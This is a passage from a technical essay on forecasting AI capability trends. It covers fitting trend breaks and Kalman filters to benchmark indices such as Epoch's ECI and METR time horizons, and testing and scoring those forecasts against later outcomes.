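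Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

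Estimates of when progress sped up differ. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and found that progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, but dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the most likely cause of the ECI's acceleration, in September 2024, five months after the bend.

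The early date may be a result of the method, because a bent line cannot represent a sudden jump and has to steepen before it. Lines fitted to the frontier scores that Epoch AI publishes rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In September 2024 the reasoning line was about 5 points higher. If extended backwards, the lines meet in February 2024, but nothing in particular needs to have happened then.

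There may have been a second change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the ECI, five points more than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but add that it is "just one data point". A line through the reasoning frontier up to June 2026 predicts 168, so the score is about five months ahead of trend. (Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, which moved recent scores by about a point on average.)

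How surprising those 6 points are depends on the model. The score is more than four standard deviations too high by the usual formula for a fitted line. It would be a little under two standard deviations from the prediction of a filter with the earlier invented values of Q = 1 and R = 4 and no reading since June. The results differ because the filter allows for random changes in capability over the five months and the line doesn't.

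Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's inside look at Anthropic's progress. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The comparison period starts at about the time of the first break, so this speed-up would be in addition to the earlier one.

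Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

It is also unclear whether the change was a jump or a new pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The scores of unreleased models make a change of pace more likely. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Mythos jumped ahead because Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of computing power, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. A jump of 6 points adds 6 points to a forecast a year ahead, while a doubling of the pace adds 14.

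### How soon a change can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested their bent-line method on simulated data. They made capability growth speed up suddenly in a known year, generated benchmark scores, estimated capability from the scores, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates. They counted the result as an acceleration if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

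With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did, and the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

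The method also falsely reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace never changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method always detects a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only 23% at the average false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On the real data, the factor of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2.

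A Kalman filter can show how much of the speed of detection comes from tolerating false alarms. Suppose a fixed-drift filter has Q = 1, R = 4 and monthly readings, and the true pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year. The forecaster divides each innovation since the suspected change by its standard deviation, sums the results, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of readings. If nothing has changed, this statistic follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of detecting the doubling passes one half after five months if the threshold allows 5% false alarms, and after one month if it allows 38%.

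Even the five-month figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the forecaster knows which month to start from. Someone who tries every possible starting month will get more false alarms and so needs a higher threshold.

### One jump or one freak score

Suppose a reading comes in 10 points above the prediction. With Q = 1 and R = 4, that is 3.9 standard deviations, which should happen about once in 10,000 readings. Either capability has jumped or the score is badly wrong. A filter with fixed variances moves its estimate up by 3.9 points in both cases. The table shows the error in the estimate afterwards, ignoring all other noise. For comparison, it includes a filter with Q raised to 9 to catch jumps.

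| Readings, counting the surprise | After a real jump, Q = 1 | After a real jump, Q = 9 | After a freak score, Q = 1 | After a freak score, Q = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.1 | −2.5 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 2 | −3.7 | −0.6 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| 3 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The higher Q nearly removes the lag after a jump, but it also moves the estimate three quarters of the way from its predicted value to an outlying score. If the true Q is still 1 in most months, the higher setting raises the standard deviation of the error in estimated current capability from 1.25 to 1.57 points in those months, and makes the interval for a year ahead almost three times as wide.

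Neither filter reports any trouble, because the readings don't affect its reported variance.

Outlier scores distort forecasts more when the filter allows the slope to change. In the earlier example with Q_s = 0.01, a score 10 points too high raises the year-ahead forecast by about 9 points.

The next reading usually shows which of the two happened, but a filter with a fixed gain does not use this information. Each alternative below either uses it or requires the forecaster to choose one explanation in advance.

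### Putting in a break by hand

The simplest repair is for the forecaster to choose the date when something changed and add a large one-off variance to the level, the slope or both at that date. Adding 100 to the variance of the level raises the gain for the next reading from 0.39 to 0.96, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the new score.

Once the slope is freed, the filter has to estimate it again from few readings. With monthly readings, R = 4 and no process noise, the new slope has a standard error of 0.48 points a month after six readings and 0.17 after twelve. In a forecast one year ahead, those slope errors contribute standard errors of 5.7 and 2.0 points. The wide interval after a break fairly reflects how little anyone knows about the new pace.

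Choosing the date is harder, and the result can depend heavily on it, as the ECI's reasoning frontier shows. If the data are split at GPT-5, in August 2025, the frontier rose at 14.8 points per year before that model and 14.9 points per year from then until June 2026, which is almost no acceleration. If the split is at GPT-5 Pro, two months later, the rate increased from 12.8 to 18.2 points per year, an acceleration of 42%. These rates are slopes between end points, not fitted lines.

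Choosing the break date for a reason outside the series, such as the release of the first reasoning models, protects against picking the date that gives the most striking result. But companies kept releasing non-reasoning models after that date, and the best scores among them were still rising in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 5 points less than OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored in December. Epoch AI's two lines therefore group models by type rather than date. A filter can do the same by tracking two latent capabilities and forecasting from the higher one.

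A dated break also does not account for later breaks. A forecaster who adds one for 2024 and then forecasts 2028 with a small Q is assuming that no others will occur in between.

### Switching between regimes

A *regime-switching* filter allows for a break in any month, with some probability. It runs several filters side by side, each with its own variances, and weights them by how well they predicted the latest reading.

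Suppose there are three kinds of month. In an ordinary month, Q = 1 and R = 4. In a jump month Q is 100, and in a freak month R is 100. Jump months and freak months each have a probability of 2%. A reading then arrives 10 points above the prediction. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of the reading gives:

| Kind of month | Probability before the reading | Probability after it | Estimate moves up by |
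|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 7% | 3.9 points |
| Jump | 2% | 46% | 9.6 points |
| Freak score | 2% | 46% | 0.2 points |

The filter now gives a probability close to 1 that something unusual happened, but the data so far don't help distinguish a jump in capability from a freak score. The two are equally probable only because the prior made them so. If the forecaster had assumed that freak scores were five times as common as jumps, a freak score would now be five times as probable as a jump. The average estimate is 4.9 points above the old trend, but the true value is rather unlikely to be there, because capability is probably either close to 10 points above the trend or close to the trend itself. A forecast should show both possibilities.

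The next month's score largely settles whether this was a jump or a freak score. If it is also 10 points above the old trend, the probability of a jump rises to 98%. If it is back on the trend, the probability of a freak score rises to 94%.

This approach represents the forecaster's problem better than the others do, but it has two practical difficulties. The number of possible histories triples every month, so the program has to merge or drop the less likely ones. The public series also contain only one fairly clear break and perhaps a second, which is too few to estimate how often breaks occur, so the forecaster has to assume a probability and show how the forecast changes with it.

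A forecaster can use knowledge of how benchmarks fail to set the prior probability of outliers. For example, hosting faults mostly lower scores, so low outliers can be given a higher prior probability than high ones. This doesn't work for a frontier series, which discards the low scores.

When a model's score is unexpected, retesting the model is better than waiting or guessing. A second evaluation with a different scaffold and different questions can show within days whether the model's capability jumped or the score was a fluke.

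### Variances that adapt

An *adaptive* filter adjusts its variances based on its recent errors. A simple version averages the last six squared innovations, each divided by its predicted variance F. The average should be about 1. If it is much higher, the filter raises Q until the predicted and actual errors match.

With so few readings, the average is noisy enough to exceed 1.5 about 17% of the time even when the variances are exactly right. A longer window makes the average steadier but slower to respond, and a frontier series that gains a reading every month or two might take a year or more to fill the window.

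Large errors also don't show whether Q or R is wrong. A single freak score 10 points too high adds 15 to the sum, which is enough to push the six-reading average above 2.5. A filter that raises Q in response will give too much weight to any new bad score until the freak score leaves the window. The correlation between neighbouring innovations could separate the two causes, but estimating it takes even more data.

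Adapting the noise settings over time works best when volatility changes slowly and the change lasts, for example if companies move from a few large releases a year to many small ones. The adjustment comes late when there is a single break in the trend. Greenberg and colleagues' method of choosing Q and R to minimise past errors has a related limit, because it gives a single compromise pair of values for both calm and turbulent periods.

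### Discounting surprising readings

Other methods guard against bad scores by giving less weight to readings far from the filter's prediction. The crudest method rejects any reading more than, say, three standard deviations away. That works for a single bad score, but after a real jump of 10 points the filter would reject five good readings in a row. It would accept the sixth only because the variance of its estimate had grown enough by then.

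A gentler method replaces the Gaussian distribution of measurement errors with a heavier-tailed one, usually Student's t. Under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, large errors are uncommon but plausible. If the prediction has its usual variance and R = 4 sets the scale of the errors, a reading 10 points too high raises the most probable value of capability by 1.2 points, compared with 3.9 under a Gaussian. The exact calculation no longer reduces to a mean and a variance, so the forecaster has to approximate it or use simulation, which is manageable with 30 readings.

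Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, keep the simple Gaussian recursion and change the update. Their filter calculates a weight from the size of the innovation:

k² = 1 / (1 + e²/(cF))

where c is a threshold that the user sets. It then replaces R with R/(2k²), so that a surprising reading counts as a noisier one, and also shifts the reading slightly. The next table applies their formulas to the running example with c = 4, a value chosen for illustration.

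| Reading above prediction by | Ordinary filter moves by | Robust filter moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 points | 3.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 points | 7.8 points | 1.5 points |

Beyond a certain size, a larger error has less effect on the estimate. Reimann and Reich prove that no single reading, however extreme, can move the estimate by more than a fixed amount. One drawback, shown in the first row, is that the robust filter reacts too strongly to ordinary readings, because the formula halves R when k² is close to 1. Reimann and Reich acknowledge that the method is not optimal when the errors are Gaussian, and their simulations show a trade-off between robustness and stability.

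A bigger problem for AI forecasting is that all these methods treat a surprising reading as a measurement fault, so they discount the readings that would signal a breakthrough. A forecaster worried about missing an acceleration should not use them alone. Using heavy-tailed distributions for changes in capability as well as for measurement errors removes this bias, but then, as in the regime-switching example, the first surprising reading could be either a measurement fault or a real change in capability.

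With the short series available, a small set of regimes with stated probabilities is probably the best choice, because it keeps both explanations for a surprising score in the forecast. The score may reflect a change in the pace of progress or a large measurement error, and the forecast allows for both until a second reading or a retest rules one out.

### Four shapes that fit the same data

A break is a sudden departure from the trend. The trend itself may also curve, and the data give little information about how. In early 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of each model together, trying four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line; a quadratic and a power law, which can both accelerate; and an S-curve, which levels off.

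All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well. The line and quadratic forecasts, given in the earlier discussion of threshold dates, differ by ten months for a horizon of one month of work and by more than two years for one of 125 years. The power law falls between them, reaching one month in January 2028 and 125 years in June 2030. For a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior, so they contained almost no information about it.

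A METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out the oldest models and that some of the shapes would not fit the record back to 2019. When the author added the older data, the four shapes still scored about equally, but no single smooth curve closely followed a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line with a break may well have done better, but the author did not try one.

The reanalysis also argued that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long, but that claim has held up less well. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suggested that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute hardly affects the 50% horizon, so that series is the safer input for a filter.

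### The argument for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for the S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. The S-curve's typical error on these models was 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

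This comparison is weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair, because they measured errors in minutes while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, only the newest models matter, because a 20% error is a fraction of a second for GPT-2 and half an hour for a model with a horizon of two and a half hours. The measurements are also too rough to distinguish errors of 5 and 18 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5 on its later task suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which is far wider than either error.

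Ge and colleagues' more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, to explain why growth could look exponential and then stop. As one technology levels off, the next keeps the product growing roughly exponentially, until the last one levels off too. They prove this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. In their fit, the underlying language models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026. Their forecast diverges from METR's in about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is a new breakthrough.

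Later results fit neither version. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. o3, released seven weeks before the single curve's inflection point, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which puts that curve's ceiling at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the date printed on the preprint, and METR's 95% interval for its horizon starts at 5.3 hours, above that ceiling. The two-part model predicted that growth would be slowing by mid-2026, but the ECI frontier rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, about twice the earlier pace.

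This evidence is indirect because the ECI is not measured in hours, and defenders of the model could answer that a new breakthrough has arrived. But the model gives no way to recognise a breakthrough except by the growth it was meant to explain. Ge and colleagues presented the model to show how fragile extrapolation is, not as a firm forecast, and the four equally good fits support their point.

### Building the shape into the filter

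The local linear trend model always extends the latest slope. Multiplying the slope by a constant each month lets the model represent other shapes. A constant below 1 makes progress level off, and one above 1 makes it accelerate. The table shows the forecast gain when the latest slope is 1.5 points a month.

| Monthly change in slope | Gain after 3 months | Gain after 12 months | Gain after 24 months |
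|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 4.1 points | 13.1 points | 20.2 points |
| None | 4.5 points | 18.0 points | 36.0 points |
| +5% | 5.0 points | 25.1 points | 70.1 points |

After three months the forecasts are within a point of each other, which is less than the error in a single reading. After two years they are 50 points apart. Most of the two years will have passed before the readings can be used to tell the forecasts apart.

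The forecaster can run all three filters and average their forecasts, as with different values of Q, but must base the weights mainly on arguments about causes. Cotra (2026) expects AI to speed up researchers increasingly as it improves, which favours a constant above 1 (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget. A forecaster who finds both arguments plausible should publish the three forecasts beside the average, because the average two-year forecast of 42 points describes none of them well.

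## Testing whether the filter's forecasts can be trusted

The easiest test uses numbers the filter has already produced. Each innovation e is the error in a one-step-ahead forecast, and F is the variance the filter predicted for that error. When the model and its variances are right, the innovations of a settled filter are independent draws from a single Gaussian with variance F. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) relies on this standard result. Before looking at any long forecast, a reviewer can therefore check whether the innovations are independent and whether their variance matches F.

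### Size and correlation of the innovations

The squared forecast error divided by its predicted variance, e²/F, should average about 1. A higher average means the errors are larger than the filter predicts, and a lower one means they are smaller.

Neighbouring innovations should also be uncorrelated. If the gain is too low, the filter needs many months to absorb a real change, so several readings in a row land on the same side of their predictions and the correlation is positive. If the gain is too high, the filter chases a measurement error and the next reading tends to land on the other side. For a settled filter with gain K,

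correlation = (1 − K) − R/S

where R is the true measurement variance and S is the actual variance of the innovations. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a true Q of 1 and a true R of 4 (both invented).

| Assumed value | Average of e²/F | Correlation between neighbours | Approximate chance that ten readings reveal a wrong average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 0.04 | 2.2 | +0.49 | 40% |
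| Q = 25 | 0.25 | −0.37 | 75% |
| R = 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.27 | 85% |
| R = 32 | 0.20 | +0.32 | 85% |
| Both a quarter of the true value | 4.0 | 0 | 90% |

The last column comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of squared independent Gaussian values, each with variance 1. With correct variances, the sum of ten values of e²/F lies between 3.2 and 20.5 in 95% of cases, so their average lies between 0.32 and 2.05. When Q is 0.04, the expected average is 2.2, barely outside that range. The positive correlation also makes the average vary a lot between series, and the average exceeds 2.05 only about 40% of the time.

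Even that is too optimistic for a new series, because the table assumes that the filter has settled, and the lag caused by a low Q takes time to build up. If the filter starts with a variance of 4, as in the worked example, the expected average over the first ten readings is only 1.4. A setting that makes year-ahead intervals more than four times too narrow would usually pass the test.

The correlation test isn't much stronger. A correlation estimated from n readings has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, so a true correlation of 0.49 reaches the usual significance threshold only after about 16 readings.

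Using the same data to fit the settings and to test them can also make the first test useless. If the forecaster sets R with the likelihood formula, as the average of e²/f, the average of e²/F over those readings is exactly 1, however wrong Q may be. The reviewer should ask for innovations from readings that arrived after the forecaster fixed the settings. On the original readings, the correlation between neighbouring innovations is more informative. In the earlier case where R was fixed at 1 and the fitted Q rose to 5.4, e²/F averages 1.1, which looks fine, but the correlation is −0.36.

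El Kolei and Patras search for the parameters that make the correlations as small as possible. In a simulated example, they started from guesses of 0.8 and 2.8 for two parameters and estimated 0.907 and 2.97, close to the true values of 0.9 and 3. But they had 500 observations, and a frontier series has about twenty.

If the average of e²/F is not close to 1 but successive forecast errors are nearly uncorrelated, multiplying both Q and R by that average corrects the widths of the forecast intervals without changing the steady-state gain. The ratio Q/R should be higher if the correlation is clearly positive and lower if it is clearly negative.

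### Designing a backtest

One-step errors and the fit to past data are both weak evidence of how accurate a forecast will be a year ahead. METR reports an R² of 0.98 for its trend line, a figure that Ge and colleagues repeat, but any steadily rising series will give a high R². With a drift of 1.5, the earlier line through 24 monthly readings has an R² of about 0.95, although its 95% interval a year ahead was right only about half the time. Held-out tests may not check forecasts either. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on unseen tasks, which shows whether a measurement is sound but not whether a trend will continue.

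A backtest repeats the forecaster's whole procedure from past dates:

1. Pick a date by which ten or so readings were available.
2. Collect the readings published by then, with the values they had at the time.
3. Fit Q, the drift and any other unknowns to those readings alone.
4. Forecast the readings 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, with their variances.
5. Move to the date of the next reading, add it to the data and start again from step 2.

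An *expanding window* test fits the filter to all the readings up to each start date, then checks its forecasts against later ones. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves used this method. Releases won't fall exactly 3 or 12 months after each start date, so the forecaster should predict the nearest reading and record its true lead time.

Step 2 matters because ECI scores change after publication. Lee listed Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra 169 in November. A backtest that starts from 169 uses a score three points higher than the one available when Lee wrote, a difference of about two months of progress.

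A similar problem arises when the outcome is measured on a newer version of the task suite than the forecast used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its suite. One doubling on Time Horizon 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast of three doublings on the old version would therefore be exactly right if the outcome were about 3.6 doublings on the new one.

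A test should compare the filter's forecasts with those from a straight line, exponential smoothing and the latest value. For a fair comparison, the last two should include the drift, since forecasts of no change will be too low when scores are rising. The filter may then be only slightly more accurate. With Q = 1, R = 4 and a known drift, its typical error in predicting a reading is 12% lower than that of the latest value plus drift at three months, and 6% lower at twelve. Once the filter settles, it is equivalent to exponential smoothing plus drift, so any gain over smoothing would come mostly from handling irregular dates and unequal measurement errors.

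Backtests can't remove the hindsight that goes into a filter's design. A forecaster who builds a filter today knows that reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and may allow for breaks in the trend because of it. Trying twenty versions and reporting the one with the best backtest also lets later data influence the design.

### Overlapping forecasts

A forecaster who makes a 12-month forecast every month for two years gets 24 results, but neighbouring forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so one unexpected jump can throw off 12 of them. If most of the error comes from random changes in capability, the 24 squared errors carry about as much information as three or four independent ones. Three-month forecasts overlap less and give more evidence from the same data, but they hardly test the slope.

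*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. A backtest can measure it only for readings, because nobody observes latent capability, and the measurement error in readings partly hides a bad noise setting. With Q set to 0.04, the 95% interval for capability a year ahead contains the truth 34% of the time, while the 95% interval for a reading contains it 66% of the time. A reviewer who objects whenever at least two of three independent forecasts of readings miss would object less than 1% of the time if the settings were correct, and only about 27% of the time with this bad setting.

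### Scores for a whole distribution

Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, since an absurdly wide interval never misses. A *proper score* solves this by rewarding forecasters, on average, for stating the probabilities they really believe. Two are common. The *log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation s and error e it is

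½ ln(2πs²) + e²/(2s²)

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. It has the same units as the reading and equals the absolute error when the forecast has no spread. Lower is better for both. The expected scores below are for a reading 12 months ahead, again with a true Q of 1 and R = 4.

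| Assumed Q | Typical error | Inside 95% interval | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.84 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 80% | 3.10 | 2.5 |
| 1 (correct) | 4.2 | 95% | 2.85 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | nearly 100% | 3.08 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 4.4 | 100% | 3.81 | 4.5 |

The typical error is nearly the same in every row, but both scores are best at the correct Q. The log loss penalizes a Q 25 times too low and one 25 times too high about equally, while the CRPS penalizes the high Q, which makes the forecast too wide, much more. The log loss deserves more weight when the main concern is being surprised by an extreme result. In a short backtest, neither score can reliably detect a Q that is wrong by a factor of four, because a difference of 0.25 in log loss is smaller than the chance variation in an average of three or four independent scores.

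### Smoothing against the latest score

The nearest published test of these methods on AI scores is by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They ran 19 open models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) on 12 datasets whose questions carry dates, such as patents, court decisions and reports of software flaws. They grouped each model's results by the date of the questions, then predicted its score on the next year's or next month's questions. The monthly test left out two datasets with poor dates. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

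| Method | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Smoothing with a fading slope | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| Chronos-2, a neural forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

On monthly data, smoothing gave forecast errors about a fifth smaller than using the latest score as the forecast. On annual data, the latest score did slightly better. We would expect this from the noise ratio, since a monthly score is based on fewer questions than an annual one and less real change happens between readings. Adding a slope didn't help on monthly or annual data. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 28 models, the latest score and a straight line both had errors of about 8.5 points, compared with 9.1 for smoothing.

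These results don't show that smoothing forecasts AI progress well. Each model in the study stays fixed, so its scores change over time because the questions do. A capability series follows new models and has a strong upward trend that these series mostly lack. Thomas and colleagues also scored only point forecasts one period ahead.

The error analysis is useful for any backtest across several series. At monthly resolution, forecasting with the latest score gave an error 19.8% lower than forecasting with the historical average. Removing the error common to all the models reduced this advantage to 3.3%. Nineteen models tested on the same questions provide much less evidence than nineteen independent tests.

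### Benchmark forecasts and what happened

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts of progress across models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways of predicting frontier models' scores, using an expanding window on 38 models and six benchmarks. Predicting a score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Forecasting a single capability number first and then converting it to a score reduced the error to 8.2 points when that number summarised the models' other benchmark scores, and to 9.5 when it was a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. This supports forecasting latent capability first, as a filter would. The evidence is thin, however, and they warn that some of their test windows lasted only two months.

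They also published forecasts for January 2026, which can now be scored. So can a survey of 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025, whose results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
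| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

(The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for the first two assume the best available scaffolds, and the one for RE-Bench a basic scaffold. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches human experts.)

The survey medians were good overall, but their misses are easier to compare on the logit scale than in percentage points. On that scale, the SWE-bench Verified score was 0.55 below the survey median and the OSWorld score was 0.57 above it, although the gaps are 7 and 13 percentage points. The largest miss was 1.03, on Cybench. The two sets of forecasts erred in the same direction on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. A third forecast, from the scenario *AI 2027*, was also too high on SWE-bench Verified. It was 85% by mid-2025, when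 the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Forecasters who read the same trends and arguments tend to share their mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy.

Coverage needs a second measure because a very wide interval is likely to contain the outcome. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An AI passed 1 before the end of 2025, which was inside the interval, but the interval spanned almost eight years.

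Few forecasts of the ECI itself can be checked yet. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including one that the record ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by December, at 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174. The five-point miss equals about four months of progress, and it will grow if a model sets a new record before the end of the year. Epoch AI's new way of calculating the index may account for part of the miss, perhaps a point. With Q = 1 and R = 4, a five-point miss is 1.2 standard deviations for a reading a year ahead, which is unremarkable. Cotra gave no interval for the ECI, so we can't tell whether the forecast was overconfident.

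A year earlier the errors had gone the other way, and Cotra had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In August 2026, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that AI was reaching a separate set of task milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Since the errors can change direction, I wouldn't correct next year's forecast for a bias estimated from last year's.

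According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the pace had increased. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.84 doublings. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 had a larger error, 0.93 doublings. A fair score has to combine the two, which gives a standard deviation of 1.25 doublings. A result of 48 hours, measured with the same error, would then be 0.8 standard deviations from the median, rather than the 1.2 obtained from the forecast's uncertainty alone. The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November also make scoring harder, because Cotra's forecast referred to the earlier suite.

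A full distribution is easier to score. In March 2026, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 29% chance to a score between 170 and 175. If the record stays at 174, the market's log loss is −ln(0.29), or 1.24. Spreading the probability evenly over the market's eight ranges would have scored 2.08. A Gaussian centred on Cotra's 169, with the standard deviation of 4.2 points implied by Q = 1 and R = 4, would have given that range 33% and scored 1.11. One outcome isn't enough to show whether the Gaussian or the market is the better forecaster, particularly as the forecasts date from different months.

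### Multiplying and dividing the variances by four

Testing on short series leaves much uncertain, so the forecaster should also show how much the forecast depends on the noise settings. The following table gives forecasts of capability 12 months ahead, with 95% intervals, for the four-reading example with Q and R each divided by four, left unchanged and multiplied by four.

| | R = 1 | R = 4 | R = 16 |
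|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 0.25 | 175.3 ± 3.6 | 175.0 ± 4.0 | 174.6 ± 4.6 |
| Q = 1 | 175.7 ± 7.0 | 175.3 ± 7.2 | 174.8 ± 7.7 |
| Q = 4 | 176.0 ± 13.7 | 175.7 ± 13.9 | 175.2 ± 14.4 |

The central forecasts differ by at most 1.4 points, less than one month of drift, but the widest interval is four times as wide as the narrowest, almost entirely because of Q. The probabilities of extreme results vary even more. With R = 4, the chance that capability exceeds 180 is 0.6% if Q is 0.25, 10% if Q is 1 and 27% if Q is 4. Readers therefore need the intervals and probabilities as well as the central forecast.

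The same check is worth running on the drift, because an error of 0.25 points a month moves every entry by three points. It is also worth running on the slope variance Q_s in a local linear trend model, especially for forecasts beyond a year. If the forecaster normally fits Q after fixing R, refitting Q for each R is also worthwhile, because a low R can produce a high Q.

ErnestScribbler gives a good example of how to report which conclusions depend on modeling choices. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the intervals for METR's time horizons by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time hardly changed.

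### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Find out which index, version and date will settle the forecast, and what happens if the index changes first. Manifold's rules, for example, allow the market to adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous.
2. Check whether the interval is for latent capability, for one model's reading or for the highest score published by a date.
3. Convert the interval into months of progress. If a two-year interval is hardly wider than a three-month one, the forecaster has probably left out process noise or uncertainty about the slope.
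4. Ask where Q and R came from. Treat an estimate of exactly zero for either as a warning.
5. Ask for the innovations since the forecaster last changed the settings, and look at their average size and correlation.
6. Count the backtest's non-overlapping outcomes, and check that it used the data available at the time.
7. Compare its log loss or CRPS with those of a straight line, exponential smoothing and the latest value plus drift.
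8. Ask for the interval with Q four times larger. If the decision at stake would change, the original interval is too fragile to settle it.
9. Look for earlier forecasts by the same person, including the ones that failed.
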